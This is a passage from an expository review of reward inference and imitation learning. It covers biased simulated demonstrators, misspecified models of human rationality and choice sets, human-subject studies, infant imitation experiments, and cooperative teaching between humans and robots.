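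More recordings of the same kind do not remove a cue that is always present. In *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learns to pick up a cup that always stands next to a bowl, and may locate the cup by looking for the bowl. The learner needs evidence about what causes the expert's actions. de Haan and colleagues train a policy for each set of features that the expert might be using, then find the right one by asking the expert about selected situations or by trying the policies out. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked. Inferring a reward function instead of copying actions does not avoid the problem. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes experiments in which rewards learned from people's preferences depended on the wrong features, even after many comparisons.

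Blindfolding carries some risk of this kind, because the learner sees the cheese on the far side of the maze and the player whose moves it copies does not. If the cheese happened to lie in the direction the player tried first in most of the training levels, the learner could come to rely on that coincidence. With 200 levels, this evidently did not do much damage.

### Copying a search and reading an objective

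Giving the demonstrator less information about the task helped a learner copy her, but an observer trying to infer her goal needs that information. The apparent conflict comes from using the recordings for two different purposes.

Suppose a robot has to find food in new two-armed mazes and cannot see which arm holds it. If it copies a walker who always knew where the food was, it picks an arm at random and stays there, so it finds the food half the time. If it copies a walker who had to search, it always finds the food, in two moves on average if each arm is one move from the junction. But an observer who wants to know where the food is in the walker's own maze learns this sooner from the informed walker, whose first turn shows it, than from the searcher, who shows it only when she stops.

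The information in the theorem has two parts that correspond to these purposes. With T for the task, Z for the demonstrator's internal state and A for her next action,

I(T; Z) = I(T; A) + I(T; Z | A).

The first part is what an observer can learn about the task from that action, and the second is what the demonstrator knew about the task but did not show in it. The proof by Zisselman and colleagues requires only the second part to be small, but they use the total because it gives a simpler statement. An action that reveals the task therefore does not in itself make copying harder. In practice, a blindfold reduces both parts. A move in the maze game is one of four and can carry at most two bits, so nearly everything a player learns from seeing the whole level belongs to the second part. Hiding the level removes most of that, along with whatever her first moves would have revealed.

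It also matters that the blindfolded players knew they wanted cheese and could recognise it when they found it. An observer could infer this goal from recordings of many levels, because every successful game ends at the cheese. If nobody had told the players what counted as success and nothing in the game showed them, a clone could still learn to search as they did, but it could not learn the purpose of the search.

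To infer the objective, an observer also needs to know what the demonstrator could see. The recordings show the whole level, so a blindfolded player appears to walk past an open route to the cheese and into a dead end. A learner that assumes she saw the same picture will conclude that she is careless or prefers dead ends. A learner that accounts for how little she could see can infer from the detour that she was looking for something, and from her turning back that she had not found it there.

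## Simulated demonstrators with known biases

Researchers program biased demonstrators so that they can compare the reward function the learner infers with the one they wrote. Chan and colleagues considered having real people act and then report what they wanted. But those reports may be biased too, and experimenters who misjudged the biases would never find out.

### Biases as errors in planning

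A rational planner can work out the value V(s) of being in each state by repeating one calculation, the Bellman update, until the numbers settle:

V(s) ← max over a of Σ P(s′ | s, a) [r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′)].

The sum is over each place s′ that action a might lead to, and P is the probability of getting there. Chan and colleagues create biased demonstrators by changing one part of this update at a time.

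| Part changed | Replacement | Resulting bias |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum over actions | An average that favours better actions | Random error, as in the Boltzmann-rational model |
| P | P to the power n, rescaled to sum to one | Too much faith in one's control (n above 1) or too little (n below 1) |
| P | P times exp(ω × value of the outcome), rescaled | Optimism (ω above 0) or pessimism (ω below 0) |
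| r | log(1 + gain) or −c log(1 + loss) | Indifference to scale, with losses looming larger as c grows |
| Sum of present and future reward | A rule that favours the larger of the two | Caring about the best moment instead of the total |
| Discounting | A lower γ, a fixed number of steps, or hyperbolic discounting | Short-sightedness |

For example, if a move succeeds 80% of the time, a demonstrator with n = 2 plans as if it succeeded 94% of the time, because 0.8²/(0.8² + 0.2²) ≈ 0.94.

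### When a bias reveals more than good planning

A bias can make someone act differently under two reward functions that a rational person would act the same way under. Suppose a walker can reach one food in one move and another in four. A good planner has a discount factor of 0.99, and a short-sighted walker has one of 0.5. Each pair of values below lists the near food first.

| Near food | Far food | Values to good planner | Good planner's choice | Values to short-sighted walker | Short-sighted walker's choice |
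|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 and 3.88 | Far | 0 and 0.5 | Far |
| 1 | 4 | 1 and 3.88 | Far | 1 and 0.5 | Near |
| 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 | Near | 1 and 0 | Near |

If only the first two rows are possible, the good planner's choice carries no information, while the short-sighted walker's carries a full bit. If only the last two are possible, it is the other way round. If all three are equally likely, both choices carry 0.918 bits. So whether a bias helps the learner depends on which tasks the learner has to tell apart.

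Chan and colleagues tested how often biases help a learner infer the reward function in 20 randomly generated environments, each with 10 states and two actions. Three states carried rewards, each at one of four levels, giving 64 candidate reward functions. The learner knew the demonstrator's bias and its exact strength, and applied Bayes' rule to recordings of 3, 15 or 30 steps. They scored the learner by the average of −log P(true reward function | behaviour).

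Given enough data, every type of bias except distorted rewards had at least one strength at which the learner did better than with a rational demonstrator. At 30 steps the best was optimism with ω = 3.16, followed by a distorted sense of control with n = 0.1 and random error with β = 10. Chan and colleagues call the distorted sense of control an illusion of control, but at n = 0.1 the demonstrator underestimates her control, treating an 80% chance as 53%. Random error helps, as before, because the learner can infer how much is at stake from how often the demonstrator errs.

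This comparison is between the best of many bias strengths and a single rational planner. Many of the other strengths, especially extreme ones, made inference worse, so the result shows that biases can help but not that a typical one does.

The effect also appeared in a driving simulation, where a driver had to merge into a lane with two slower cars. The learner had to infer which of four weights the driver gave to keeping up speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between the cars whatever the weight, so their behaviour provided less than 0.01 bits of information about it. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake when the weight was large enough, which provided about 1 of the 2 bits needed to identify the weight.

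Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate for a robot. This would help only if the robot infers the objective, because a robot that copied the short-sighted drivers would drive off the road as they did.

### Mistaking a bias for noise

The same walker shows how much harm a wrong behavioural model can do. Suppose the near food is worth 1 and the far food is worth 4, and the learner is unsure only whether the far food is worth 4 or nothing. The short-sighted walker takes the near food either way, so a learner that knows she is short-sighted stays at even odds.

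A learner that assumes the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational, with a discount factor of 0.99 and a β of 1, predicts that she will take the near food 5% of the time if the far food is worth 4, and 73% of the time if it is worth nothing. Its estimate ends up less accurate than if it had ignored her, because it puts the odds that the far food is worthless at about 14 to 1 after she takes the near food once, and about 190 to 1 after she does so twice.

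Chan and colleagues found that in their random environments too, inference was sometimes worse than keeping the initial probabilities if the learner treated every demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational with β = 10. Using the wrong model mattered far more than which bias the demonstrator had.

The learner often did better than this if it knew the type of bias but not its strength. It also did better if it confused two kinds of short-sightedness, a low discount factor and a limit on how many steps the demonstrator plans ahead. These results are more encouraging than the theorems on misspecified models, probably because a list of 64 simple reward functions leaves little room for the large offsetting rewards those theorems rely on.

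### Temptation and false belief

Evans and colleagues modelled the behaviour of people who discount hyperbolically and may hold false beliefs. They distinguished a naive planner, who expects her future self to share her present preferences, from a sophisticated one, who foresees that she will give in to temptation.

Suppose a donut is worth 10 and a meal at a vegetarian café 19, and a walker discounts a reward d moves away to 1/(1 + d) of its worth. The nearest donut shop is five moves away. The café is eight moves away, and the route to it passes a second branch of the donut shop, six moves from the start. At the start, the café's discounted value is 19/9 ≈ 2.11 and the nearest donut's is 10/6 ≈ 1.67, so a naive walker sets off for the café. One move from the second branch, the donut's discounted value is 10/2 = 5 and the café's is 19/4 = 4.75, so she gets a donut instead.

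A sophisticated walker foresees this and considers a ten-move route that avoids the shop. By that route the café is worth 19/11, or 1.73, which is more than the nearest donut is worth, so she takes it.

A learner that assumed she plans well would see the naive walk as an inefficient way to get a donut. But if the learner knows that she is naive, how she discounts and what a donut is worth to her, it can infer that she values the café at between 15 and 20. If she valued the café less, she would have gone to the nearer branch, and if she valued it more, she would have walked past the second one.

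The learner in Evans and colleagues had to infer all of these together, along with the walker's beliefs and how noisy her choices were. It started with equal probabilities over a limited range for each. In one test, the walker ate donuts twice and took the long way to the café once. The learner estimated a 0.59 probability that she preferred the café. A version without hyperbolic discounting inferred that she preferred donuts and treated the detour as noise.

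Evans and colleagues compared this answer with people's judgements, not with a known reward function. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% thought the walker preferred the café. The margin of error was seven points, so people may have been evenly divided.

In another experiment, 120 people saw evidence that the walker usually liked the café and knew that she was well informed. They rated temptation as the best explanation of her behaviour. A separate group without this background more often wrote that she did not know about the nearer branch or that she preferred the second one. The model also ranked these explanations above temptation. Agreement with people is a weaker test than agreement with the truth, and Evans and colleagues say that finding another standard is a priority.

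A correct model of temptation may not be enough to help someone resist it. According to *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024), even unlimited recordings of a naive or sophisticated planner generally leave the reward function too ambiguous to compute the best policy under a different form of discounting. A machine would need such a policy to help the walker act as she would without temptation.

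### Learning the planner from data

In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid choosing a bias in advance. They describe a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and still misses the deadline. She probably underestimated the work. A learner that assumes hyperbolic discounting might conclude that she enjoys writing late at night, and a machine acting on that conclusion might delete her draft so she could write it again.

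A planner and a reward function cannot be learned together without assumptions, so both of their methods assume that the demonstrator plans in the same way across similar environments. The first method also needs some tasks with known reward functions. It learns the planner from those tasks, then searches for the reward functions that would make this planner produce the demonstrator's behaviour in the other tasks. The second method needs no known rewards but assumes that the demonstrator is close to optimal. It trains a planner on simulated optimal behaviour, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the demonstrator's behaviour.

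In both methods, the planner is a neural network designed to approximate the Bellman update. Shah and colleagues tested the methods on 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarded squares. The demonstrators were optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, or either overconfident or underconfident about where their moves would lead. They tested each type with and without Boltzmann noise. The learner was given 8,000 demonstrated policies and, in the first method, the rewards for 7,000 of them. The scores below are the reward earned by planning with the inferred reward function, as a percentage of the maximum.

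| Method | Demonstrators without noise | Demonstrators with noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume optimal behaviour | 86.6 | 47.4 | 67.0 |
| Assume Boltzmann-rational behaviour | 74.6 | 84.8 | 79.7 |
| Learn the planner, some rewards known | 86.6 | 92.5 | 89.5 |
| Learn the planner, no rewards known | 87.0 | 85.8 | 86.4 |
| Assume optimal behaviour, with exact planning | 95.8 | 48.1 | 71.9 |

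For demonstrators without noise, learning the planner was hardly better than assuming optimal behaviour. A learner that knew only whether the demonstrator was noisy, and picked the better of the two standard assumptions, would have averaged 85.7%. Learning the biases improved on that average by less than four points with known rewards and by less than one point without them. Replacing the neural network with exact planning added about nine points for demonstrators without noise, even though the learner still wrongly assumed that they were all optimal.

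The test was also easy to do well on. Shah and colleagues suggest that a demonstrator whose actions have no noise usually reaches the best square despite her bias, and a learner that knows which square is best can do nearly as well as possible by going there and staying.

The assumption that the demonstrator is close to optimal was essential. When the second method started from an untrained planner, it recovered only 2.6% of the reward. Yet this version predicted an optimal demonstrator's moves on grids with rearranged walls more accurately than the version that started from optimal behaviour (72.4% against 63.6%), so accurate prediction did not show that a method had found the objective.

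The small gains seem to be due more to the neural planner than to learning from known rewards. *Supervised Reward Inference*, which learns to predict rewards directly from behaviour, came close to the maximum on the same benchmark with every type of demonstrator. But it can need a lot of labelled data. In simulated pick-and-place tasks where the demonstrator circled around the wrong place, it scored 0.78 after training on 1,280 tasks with 10,000 reward-labelled situations each, but only 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 situations each.

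### Options the demonstrator never considered

A learner can also be wrong about which options the demonstrator considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because she has not noticed a cheaper and larger one in dull packaging. A robot that thinks she compared the two concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

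Suppose the robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that the expensive packet is worth 1 more to her than the cheap one and that it is worth 1 less. With a β of 1, each purchase of the expensive packet multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by e, or about 2.7. After five shopping trips, the odds are 148 to 1. If the robot had modelled her as only ever seeing one packet, the odds would still be even.

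Freedman and colleagues measured the effect on four grids with lava and a goal, where the learner had to infer how the demonstrator valued lava and each extra step. They drew the demonstrator's real options and the learner's assumed options at random, in 24 combinations for each kind of mistake. The last column below is the average reward lost by assuming the wrong options, and a negative number means the mistake helped.

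| Learner's assumed options | Best option available to demonstrator | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Some of the real ones | Yes | 0.04 |
| All of the real ones and others | Yes | −0.04 |
| Some of the real ones and others | Yes | −0.001 |
| All of the real ones and others | No | 0.228 |
| Some of the real ones and others | No | 2.059 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so most mistakes did not change what the robot did. The average in the last row is high because of a few very large losses, the worst of which was 24.7. In these cases, all the demonstrator's options were bad, and the one she chose was also the worst on the learner's list. The learner then inferred the opposite of her actual objective.

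The losses in the first two rows cancel exactly. Freedman and colleagues prove that such losses cancel on average whenever the demonstrator would choose the same option from either set and the two sets are equally likely to be swapped.

They suggest that a learner should err on the side of assuming too many options, which makes the case in the second row more likely and the case in the last row less likely. The benefit in the second row is too small to support this, since individual results there varied by about 0.5 around an average of −0.04. The advice also would not have helped with the peanuts, where the robot mistakenly assumed an option that the shopper had not noticed.

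Another of their experiments has the same problem. The demonstrator considered only routes that ended at the goal, but the learner assumed she had also considered routes that avoided both the goal and the lava. The learner lost 0.666, nearly three times the average for random mistakes of that kind.

### Recognising a goal from habits

If the learner only has to identify which of a few known goals a demonstrator is pursuing, it can learn the demonstrator's habits separately for each goal. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) trains one policy per candidate goal on demonstrations labelled with that goal. Given the beginning of a new recording, it picks the goal whose policy best matches the observed actions.

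Their example is a woman who can go to a grocery to the northeast or to work in the southeast. She always walks to the grocery through a park to the north, although going east first would be just as quick. If she sets off east, an observer who knows this habit can infer that she is going to work, while one who assumes only that she takes a shortest route cannot tell where she is going. Her bias, like the short-sighted walker's, therefore helps to identify her goal.

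Elhadad and colleagues simulated this on a 9-by-9 grid, with seven training demonstrations per goal. They compared their method with one that learns an efficient policy for each goal by reinforcement learning. They measured performance by F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and mistaken identifications. After seeing 20% to 40% of a walk, their method scored 1.0, while the comparison method scored 0.3 to 0.5, about the same as guessing.

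The gains were smaller when the demonstrator had no favourite route but made pointless turns before each move. With six possible goals and 30% of the walk visible, policies trained by behavioural cloning scored 0.84, compared with 0.57 for the comparison method. With two goals and 10% visible, they scored 0.80 and the comparison method scored 0.83. In a test on a simulated robot arm with noisy movements, the gain was up to 0.4 with 2% of each recording visible, but this required 150 training demonstrations per goal.

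When the demonstrator on the grid was optimal, the comparison method beat cloning in every condition. For example, with six goals and 30% of the walk visible, the comparison method scored 0.87 and cloning scored 0.79. Learning habits from a few demonstrations therefore worsens performance when the demonstrator has none.

The method needs someone to know the goal of every training demonstration, much as Shah and colleagues' first method needs known rewards. It also assumes that the new goal is on the list and that the demonstrator's habits stay the same. It can infer that the woman is going to the grocery, but it does not determine whether she values the park or goes that way out of habit.

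### What a programmed bias leaves out

The programs in these experiments usually have one or two biases of fixed strength, chosen because researchers know how to specify them. A person may have many biases and may show each one only some of the time. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026), which concerns training language models on people's judgements of the models' answers, criticises methods that set one level of rationality for a whole situation. Such methods give less weight to every judgement made in a situation likely to cause bias, including judgements by people who avoided it.

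Experimenters also often give the learner information it would not have about a person. In most of Chan and colleagues' tests of whether biases help, the learner knew the type and strength of the bias. In the driving simulation, they also tried a method that searches for the best-fitting reward function, and started the search from the true weights. In Elhadad and colleagues' tests, the training demonstrations had the same biases as the behaviour to be recognised.

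Hong and colleagues followed their simulations with recordings of ten people, but few of the other results in this section have been checked against human data. Evidence from imitation learning suggests that such checks matter. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained over 500,000 agents to copy either programs or people. They concluded that artificial demonstrations "are not a good proxy for human data" and that methods tested only on programs may perform poorly with people.

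A simulated demonstrator has a definite reward function because a researcher wrote it, whereas a person may not have a single objective to recover.

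## Experiments with people as demonstrators and as observers

People in experiments have biases that nobody programmed, but a researcher who assigns them a task still knows what they were trying to do. In the experiments below, people demonstrate tasks to a machine, interpret someone else's actions, or act so that others will understand them.

### Mistaken beliefs about the controls

Reddy and colleagues asked 12 people to play Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Hong and colleagues also used. Players had to land between two flags, which could be at any of nine sites. Each person played 45 rounds with help from a program and 45 without, in an order that varied between people. When they played without help, they knew the objective but failed to achieve it. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average rating was 6.42 for understanding the task and 1.17 for agreement with "I didn't crash".

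The program first estimates the physics that the player has in mind. It assumes that she chooses actions by the Boltzmann formula but calculates their values from the transitions she imagines. It then searches for the transitions that make her recorded actions most probable. This requires several training tasks with known rewards, because with only one task, a belief that every button leads straight to the goal could explain any action.

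To help a player, the program works out where she expected her last command to take the spacecraft, then issues the command that will bring it closest to that place under the real physics. The best-fitting physics was slower than the real game's, which implies weaker forces, and players seemed to underestimate gravity. With help, they landed significantly more often and crashed significantly less often. Their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25.

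Nobody can compare the inferred beliefs with the players' real ones, so Reddy and colleagues treat the players' improvement as evidence that the inferred beliefs are accurate. This evidence is indirect, and the help also reduced the spacecraft's average speed by 30%, which may make landing easier whatever the player believes.

Reddy and colleagues tried to infer what users wanted only in simulation, not in their human study. The simulated users moved on a grid and had the movement commands mixed up, so that "left" might move them down. A standard method could not learn their rewards when it assumed they knew the controls, but it succeeded when it used their inferred beliefs about the controls. Estimating beliefs and rewards at the same time worked better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs first from tasks with known rewards.

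### How far to trust a demonstration

Many methods set β, the reliability parameter in the Boltzmann formula, to 1 without measuring it. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022) tested whether measuring it improves inference. Seven people moved an agent around a 10-by-10 grid with tiles of four colours, each worth a stated reward. For each of five reward functions, they gave five demonstrations and also chose the better of two routes five times.

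Demonstrating was deliberately difficult because the game ran at six steps a second and the agent kept sliding in its last direction if the person pressed nothing. People could take as long as they liked over the comparisons. For each person, the learner estimated β from four of the reward functions and used that estimate to infer the fifth. This significantly improved inference from demonstrations compared with assuming a β of 1 (p = 0.02). It made no significant difference for comparisons (p = 0.34), which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was clearest when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request (p = 0.0001). But the 35 trials came from only seven people, so they are weak evidence of how much people vary.

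Simulations and a mathematical argument, not the data from these seven people, show that overestimating β is worse than underestimating it. Suppose someone makes a choice that earns L less than her best option. Under her true reward function, the learner gives that choice a probability of at most e^(−βL). If L is 2, this is about 14% for a β of 1, but only 0.005% for a β of 5. A learner that overestimates β can therefore give the true reward function almost no probability after one mistake.

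Skalse and Abate proved that a wrong β does not change the ranking of policies, but their learner had unlimited data and could compensate for the error by rescaling every reward. The learner in Ghosal and colleagues' simulations had only five pieces of feedback and considered only reward functions of one overall scale.

In the simulations, underestimating β also did some harm, increasing the error in the reward values while barely affecting how well the learner could plan. Ghosal and colleagues also argue that if a person never errs, no reward function explains her choices better than her true one, whatever β the learner assumes. Their proof leaves out part of the Boltzmann formula, and the claim is not true in general. For example, if someone chooses A over B, a learner with a finite β rates a reward function that makes A worth 2 more than B as more likely than one that makes it worth 1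 more, even if the second is correct.

Fitting β also helped with some systematic biases. One group of simulated demonstrators was both short-sighted and too focused on the best moment. On a scale where 0 is optimal and 1 is no better than random behaviour, the learner's regret fell from 0.37 with β set to 1 to 0.11 with β fitted. A learner given the exact biases had a regret of 0.05. Fitting β did not help with optimistic demonstrators.

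Comparisons gave more information than demonstrations when people were erratic, even if people were equally reliable at both. An erratic demonstrator often does something uninformative, but the learner can leave uninformative options out of a comparison.

### What people overlook

A model with a single β represents all mistakes as the same kind of noise, but people may consistently notice some things and overlook others. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) model a driver who considers only some of the objects on the road when planning. She tends to attend to a small set of objects that still allows a good plan, but she may be biased towards or against attending to certain objects. For example, someone who has mostly driven in southern California might ignore ice.

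The method has been tested only on simulated drivers, and the learner knew the reward function. In one test, 1,000 drivers on a small grid were given random biases about ice, traffic cones and parked cars, and the method estimated the biases from 125 drives each. The estimates were good for ice and cones but worse for parked cars. Hitting a parked car carried a 100-point penalty, so even drivers with a bias against noticing parked cars usually planned around them. The method also recovered the biases of 215 simulated drivers in ten scenes from recorded traffic, using about 12 minutes of driving from each.

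Banerjee and colleagues also checked whether a learner could explain a driver crossing ice it had overlooked by assuming that the driver liked ice. They fitted a model in which the driver saw everything but could receive extra reward for driving on ice. The original driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, but the fitted model crossed mainly the first and sometimes failed to reach its destination. In this case, no reward function of the kind they tried could reproduce the behaviour caused by the driver's inattention.

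A demonstrator may also care about something but fail to show it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, give each feature of a task its own β:

P(route) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ),

where φᵢ is the amount of feature i along the route, θᵢ is how much the person values it, and βᵢ is how carefully she attends to it. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the route, so a feature she neglects looks the same as one she doesn't care about. Their method looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, and the robot then asks for new demonstrations that address them.

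Twelve people guided a real robot arm by hand to show it how to carry a mug of coffee. The researchers told them to keep the mug upright, close to the table, and away from people and from a laptop. The robot started with a fixed set of demonstrations that neglected one of these goals. It then requested three more demonstrations in one of three ways, and each person experienced all three ways.

| How the robot asked | Change in normalised reward | Workload rating | People who preferred it |
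|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Showed what it had learned so far | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named the neglected feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Only the differences in reward were statistically significant, and they depended on how the learner interpreted the new demonstrations. After naming a feature, the learner assumed that people had focused mainly on that feature and weighted the evidence accordingly. Without this weighting, the same demonstrations changed the reward by −0.017, about as poor a result as in the other conditions. When Merker and colleagues applied the weighting in all three conditions, the differences in reward were no longer significant.

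Naming the feature did change people's behaviour. Those told the feature overwhelmingly reported emphasising it, whereas those who had watched the robot often misidentified the problem. In practice, the benefit would also depend on how well the robot detects neglected features, because in this study it always named the right one.

### Infants who complete a failed act

Children can interpret some failed acts before they are two. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) showed 18-month-olds an adult who tried to do something with a toy and failed. For example, the adult's hand kept slipping off the end of a small dumbbell while trying to pull it apart. These infants never saw the completed acts, but when given the toys, they performed those acts about as often as infants who had watched the adult succeed. Infants who had seen neither the failed attempts nor the completed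 acts performed them much less often.

In a second experiment, a mechanical device made the same slipping movements. Infants pulled the dumbbell apart about 60% of the time after watching a person fail, but only about 10% of the time after watching the device. Meltzoff concluded that the infants interpreted the person's movements in terms of goals.

The toys may explain part of this result. Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002) found that infants of a similar age completed such acts about as often when they had seen only the relevant parts of the toys brought close together. An infant might therefore complete the act by seeing what the toy can do, without working out what the adult wanted. The result also depends on age, as Bellagamba and Tomasello (1999) found that 18-month-olds completed failed acts but 12-month-olds generally did not.

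Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002), in *Rational imitation in preverbal infants*, tested whether infants take an actor's constraints into account. In the study, 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a lamp by touching it with her forehead. Some infants saw her do this with her hands free, and others while she held a blanket around herself with both hands. A week later, 69% of the first group used their own heads, compared with 21% of the second. The researchers interpreted this as evidence that the infants reasoned that an adult with free hands must have had some reason to use her head, whereas an adult whose hands were occupied had no choice.

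Other laboratories have found similar differences but dispute this explanation. Paulus and colleagues (2011) point out that infants need to support themselves with their hands when they lean forward. They may therefore find it easier to copy an adult whose hands are resting on the table than one wrapped in a blanket. Beisert and colleagues (2012) argue that the blanket distracted the infants, and found that the difference disappeared once infants had time to get used to the blanket.

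Király, Csibra and Gergely (2013) found that 14-month-olds copied an odd action of this kind only if the adult had addressed them first. This suggests that infants copy such an action because they take it as a lesson, not only because they have judged its efficiency.

### How observers infer goals

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, propose that people infer goals by running a model of planning in reverse. The observer imagines how a roughly rational person would act for each possible goal, then applies Bayes' rule. To test this, they showed adults animations of a figure moving around obstacles towards one of several marked places, and asked how likely each goal was. A version of their model, which used a Boltzmann-type policy and allowed the figure to change its goal, closely matched people's moment-by-moment judgements, with a correlation above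 0.9. As with Evans and colleagues' model, this agreement does not show that people's judgements are correct.

An observer can use the same calculation to infer a goal from a failed act, but has to assume how often people with each possible goal would make the same movement. If someone trying to pull a dumbbell apart makes a slipping movement in 30% of her attempts, and someone idly handling it makes the same movement 5% of the time, each slip multiplies the odds that the person wants to pull it apart by 6. Three slips multiply them by 216.

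To infer that the demonstrator is trying to pull the toy apart, the observer must already regard that as a possible goal. He must also assume that people usually move in ways that would achieve their goals, but that their hands can slip. If he thought that people always got what they wanted, he would rule out the correct goal at her first slip. He might even conclude that she wanted to keep the toy in one piece if he thought that she usually acted against her own goals. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people share normative assumptions of this kind. Meltzoff's results suggest that children may have some of them by 18 months, but don't show whether they are born with them.

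An observer may also need to infer what the actor believes. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) gives a formula for inferring goals and beliefs together. In its simplified version, the observer lists every combination of goal and starting situation, then multiplies each combination's weight by the probability, under that combination, of each action he sees. He can then learn about the actor's surroundings as well as her goal. For example, if someone who knows the building walks straight to a closed cupboard, he can infer that it contains something she wants. But this version assumes that the actor knows everything about her surroundings, so an observer using it would misinterpret someone who went to the wrong cupboard.

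What people infer from a demonstration also depends on what they expected to see. *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Admoni and Simmons, 2022) gives the example of a delivery robot that takes two extra steps to avoid some mud. An observer can infer that crossing the mud is at least as bad for the robot as taking two steps. She may expect it to take four extra steps to avoid mud elsewhere. If it goes straight through instead, she learns that crossing is at most as bad as taking four steps; in this example, it is as bad as taking three.

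One study tested 216 people on three tasks in which a robot always acted optimally. Participants knew which features affected the robot's reward, but had to infer from demonstrations how much each one mattered. They then predicted the robot's route in new environments. The researchers rated a test as harder if fewer of the reward functions that a participant might still consider plausible would produce the optimal route. Participants found that route in 86% of easy tests, 71% of medium ones and 40% of hard ones. People therefore understood the robot's objective only partially, even though its demonstrations were optimal.

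Some participants saw demonstrations chosen to differ from what they would probably expect. Others saw demonstrations chosen by comparing the robot's route with routes that departed from it by a single action. The first group did better on hard tests (44% against 37%) but worse on easy ones (83% against 90%), with no significant difference overall. That group also reported more mental effort. Lee and colleagues suggest that the first few demonstrations may have been too surprising to follow easily.

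### Why a good lesson may be a poor performance

A person who knows that someone is learning from her can choose her actions to be informative. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this as a game between a human and a robot. Both receive the human's reward, but only the human knows the reward function, so both benefit when she teaches the robot what she wants.

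They prove that in some of these games the best demonstration is not the best performance. In their example, a human and a robot make paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple is worth 1 − θ. At first, the robot knows only that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The human goes first and can make two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

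Suppose the robot expects her to maximise her own immediate reward. If she makes two staples, it infers that θ is below 0.5 and makes 90 more staples. If she makes one of each, it infers that θ is exactly 0.5 and makes 50 of each. The table shows what happens if θ is actually 0.49.

| Human makes | Human's items are worth | Robot makes | Robot's items are worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
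| One of each | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 on her own turn and gains 4.10 on the robot's. Making two staples gives a total of 92(1 − θ), which is less than 51 whenever θ is above 41/92. By symmetry, making two paperclips is worse than making one of each whenever θ is below 51/92. She should therefore make one of each if θ is between about 0.446 and 0.554, although for her own turn alone this is the best choice only when θ is exactly 0.5. The robot infers a slightly wrong value of θ, but that value leads it to do what she wants.

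Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also simulated a robot learning to navigate a grid. The human steers the robot for the first half of the time, then it starts from a random place and acts alone. In one example, the grid has two areas of high reward. A demonstrator who simply performs well goes to the better area and stays there, so the robot learns little beyond where the highest reward is. A demonstrator who is teaching visits both areas, which gives the robot a much more accurate estimate of the rewards.

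The simulated teacher chose its route by weighing the reward it would earn against how far the route's features differed from those the robot would expect under the true reward function. Across 500 random reward functions, robots that learned from this teacher lost significantly less reward than robots that learned from the best performer. Teaching worked best when the robot expected a moderate number of errors. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing, and if it expected perfection, the teacher could not signal which reward function was correct because many of them led to the same route.

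### When the learner assumes that someone is teaching

People adjust their behaviour when they know someone will learn from it. In an experiment by Ho and colleagues, 60 people recruited online moved around grids with a goal worth 10 points and tiles of three colours. Each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. Participants earned two cents a point.

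In one condition, participants played an ordinary game. In the other, they learned that another person would watch their demonstration and then play on a different grid, and that they would receive that person's points as a bonus. These participants were more likely to visit several safe colours and to loop repeatedly over safe tiles. The loops earned them no points on their own grid, but showed the other person which colours were safe.

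*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) uses a later version of Ho and colleagues' model of teaching to examine what happens when a robot is wrong about whether someone is teaching. In this version, the teacher values the points she earns plus a bonus for each increase in an ordinary observer's belief in the true reward function.

In one example, a robot has to work out whether it may walk on the grass. It knows that the pavement is allowed, and it starts with even odds about the grass. If the grass is allowed, someone who is not teaching walks on the grass and the pavement equally often, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show that it is allowed. If the grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

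Suppose the robot sees someone on the pavement. It assigns a probability of 2/3 to the grass being forbidden if it assumes that she is not teaching, and a probability of 1 if it assumes that she is. A robot that fails to recognise a teacher is therefore less confident than it could be but still leans towards the right answer, whereas wrongly assuming that someone is teaching can make it certain of something false.

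Milli and Dragan prove a general version of this. In any game where the human and the robot share the same payoff, the four possible pairings rank as follows, from best to worst, with ties allowed:

1. The human teaches and the robot assumes teaching.
2. The human teaches and the robot does not assume it.
3. The human does not teach and the robot does not assume it.
4. The human does not teach but the robot assumes it.

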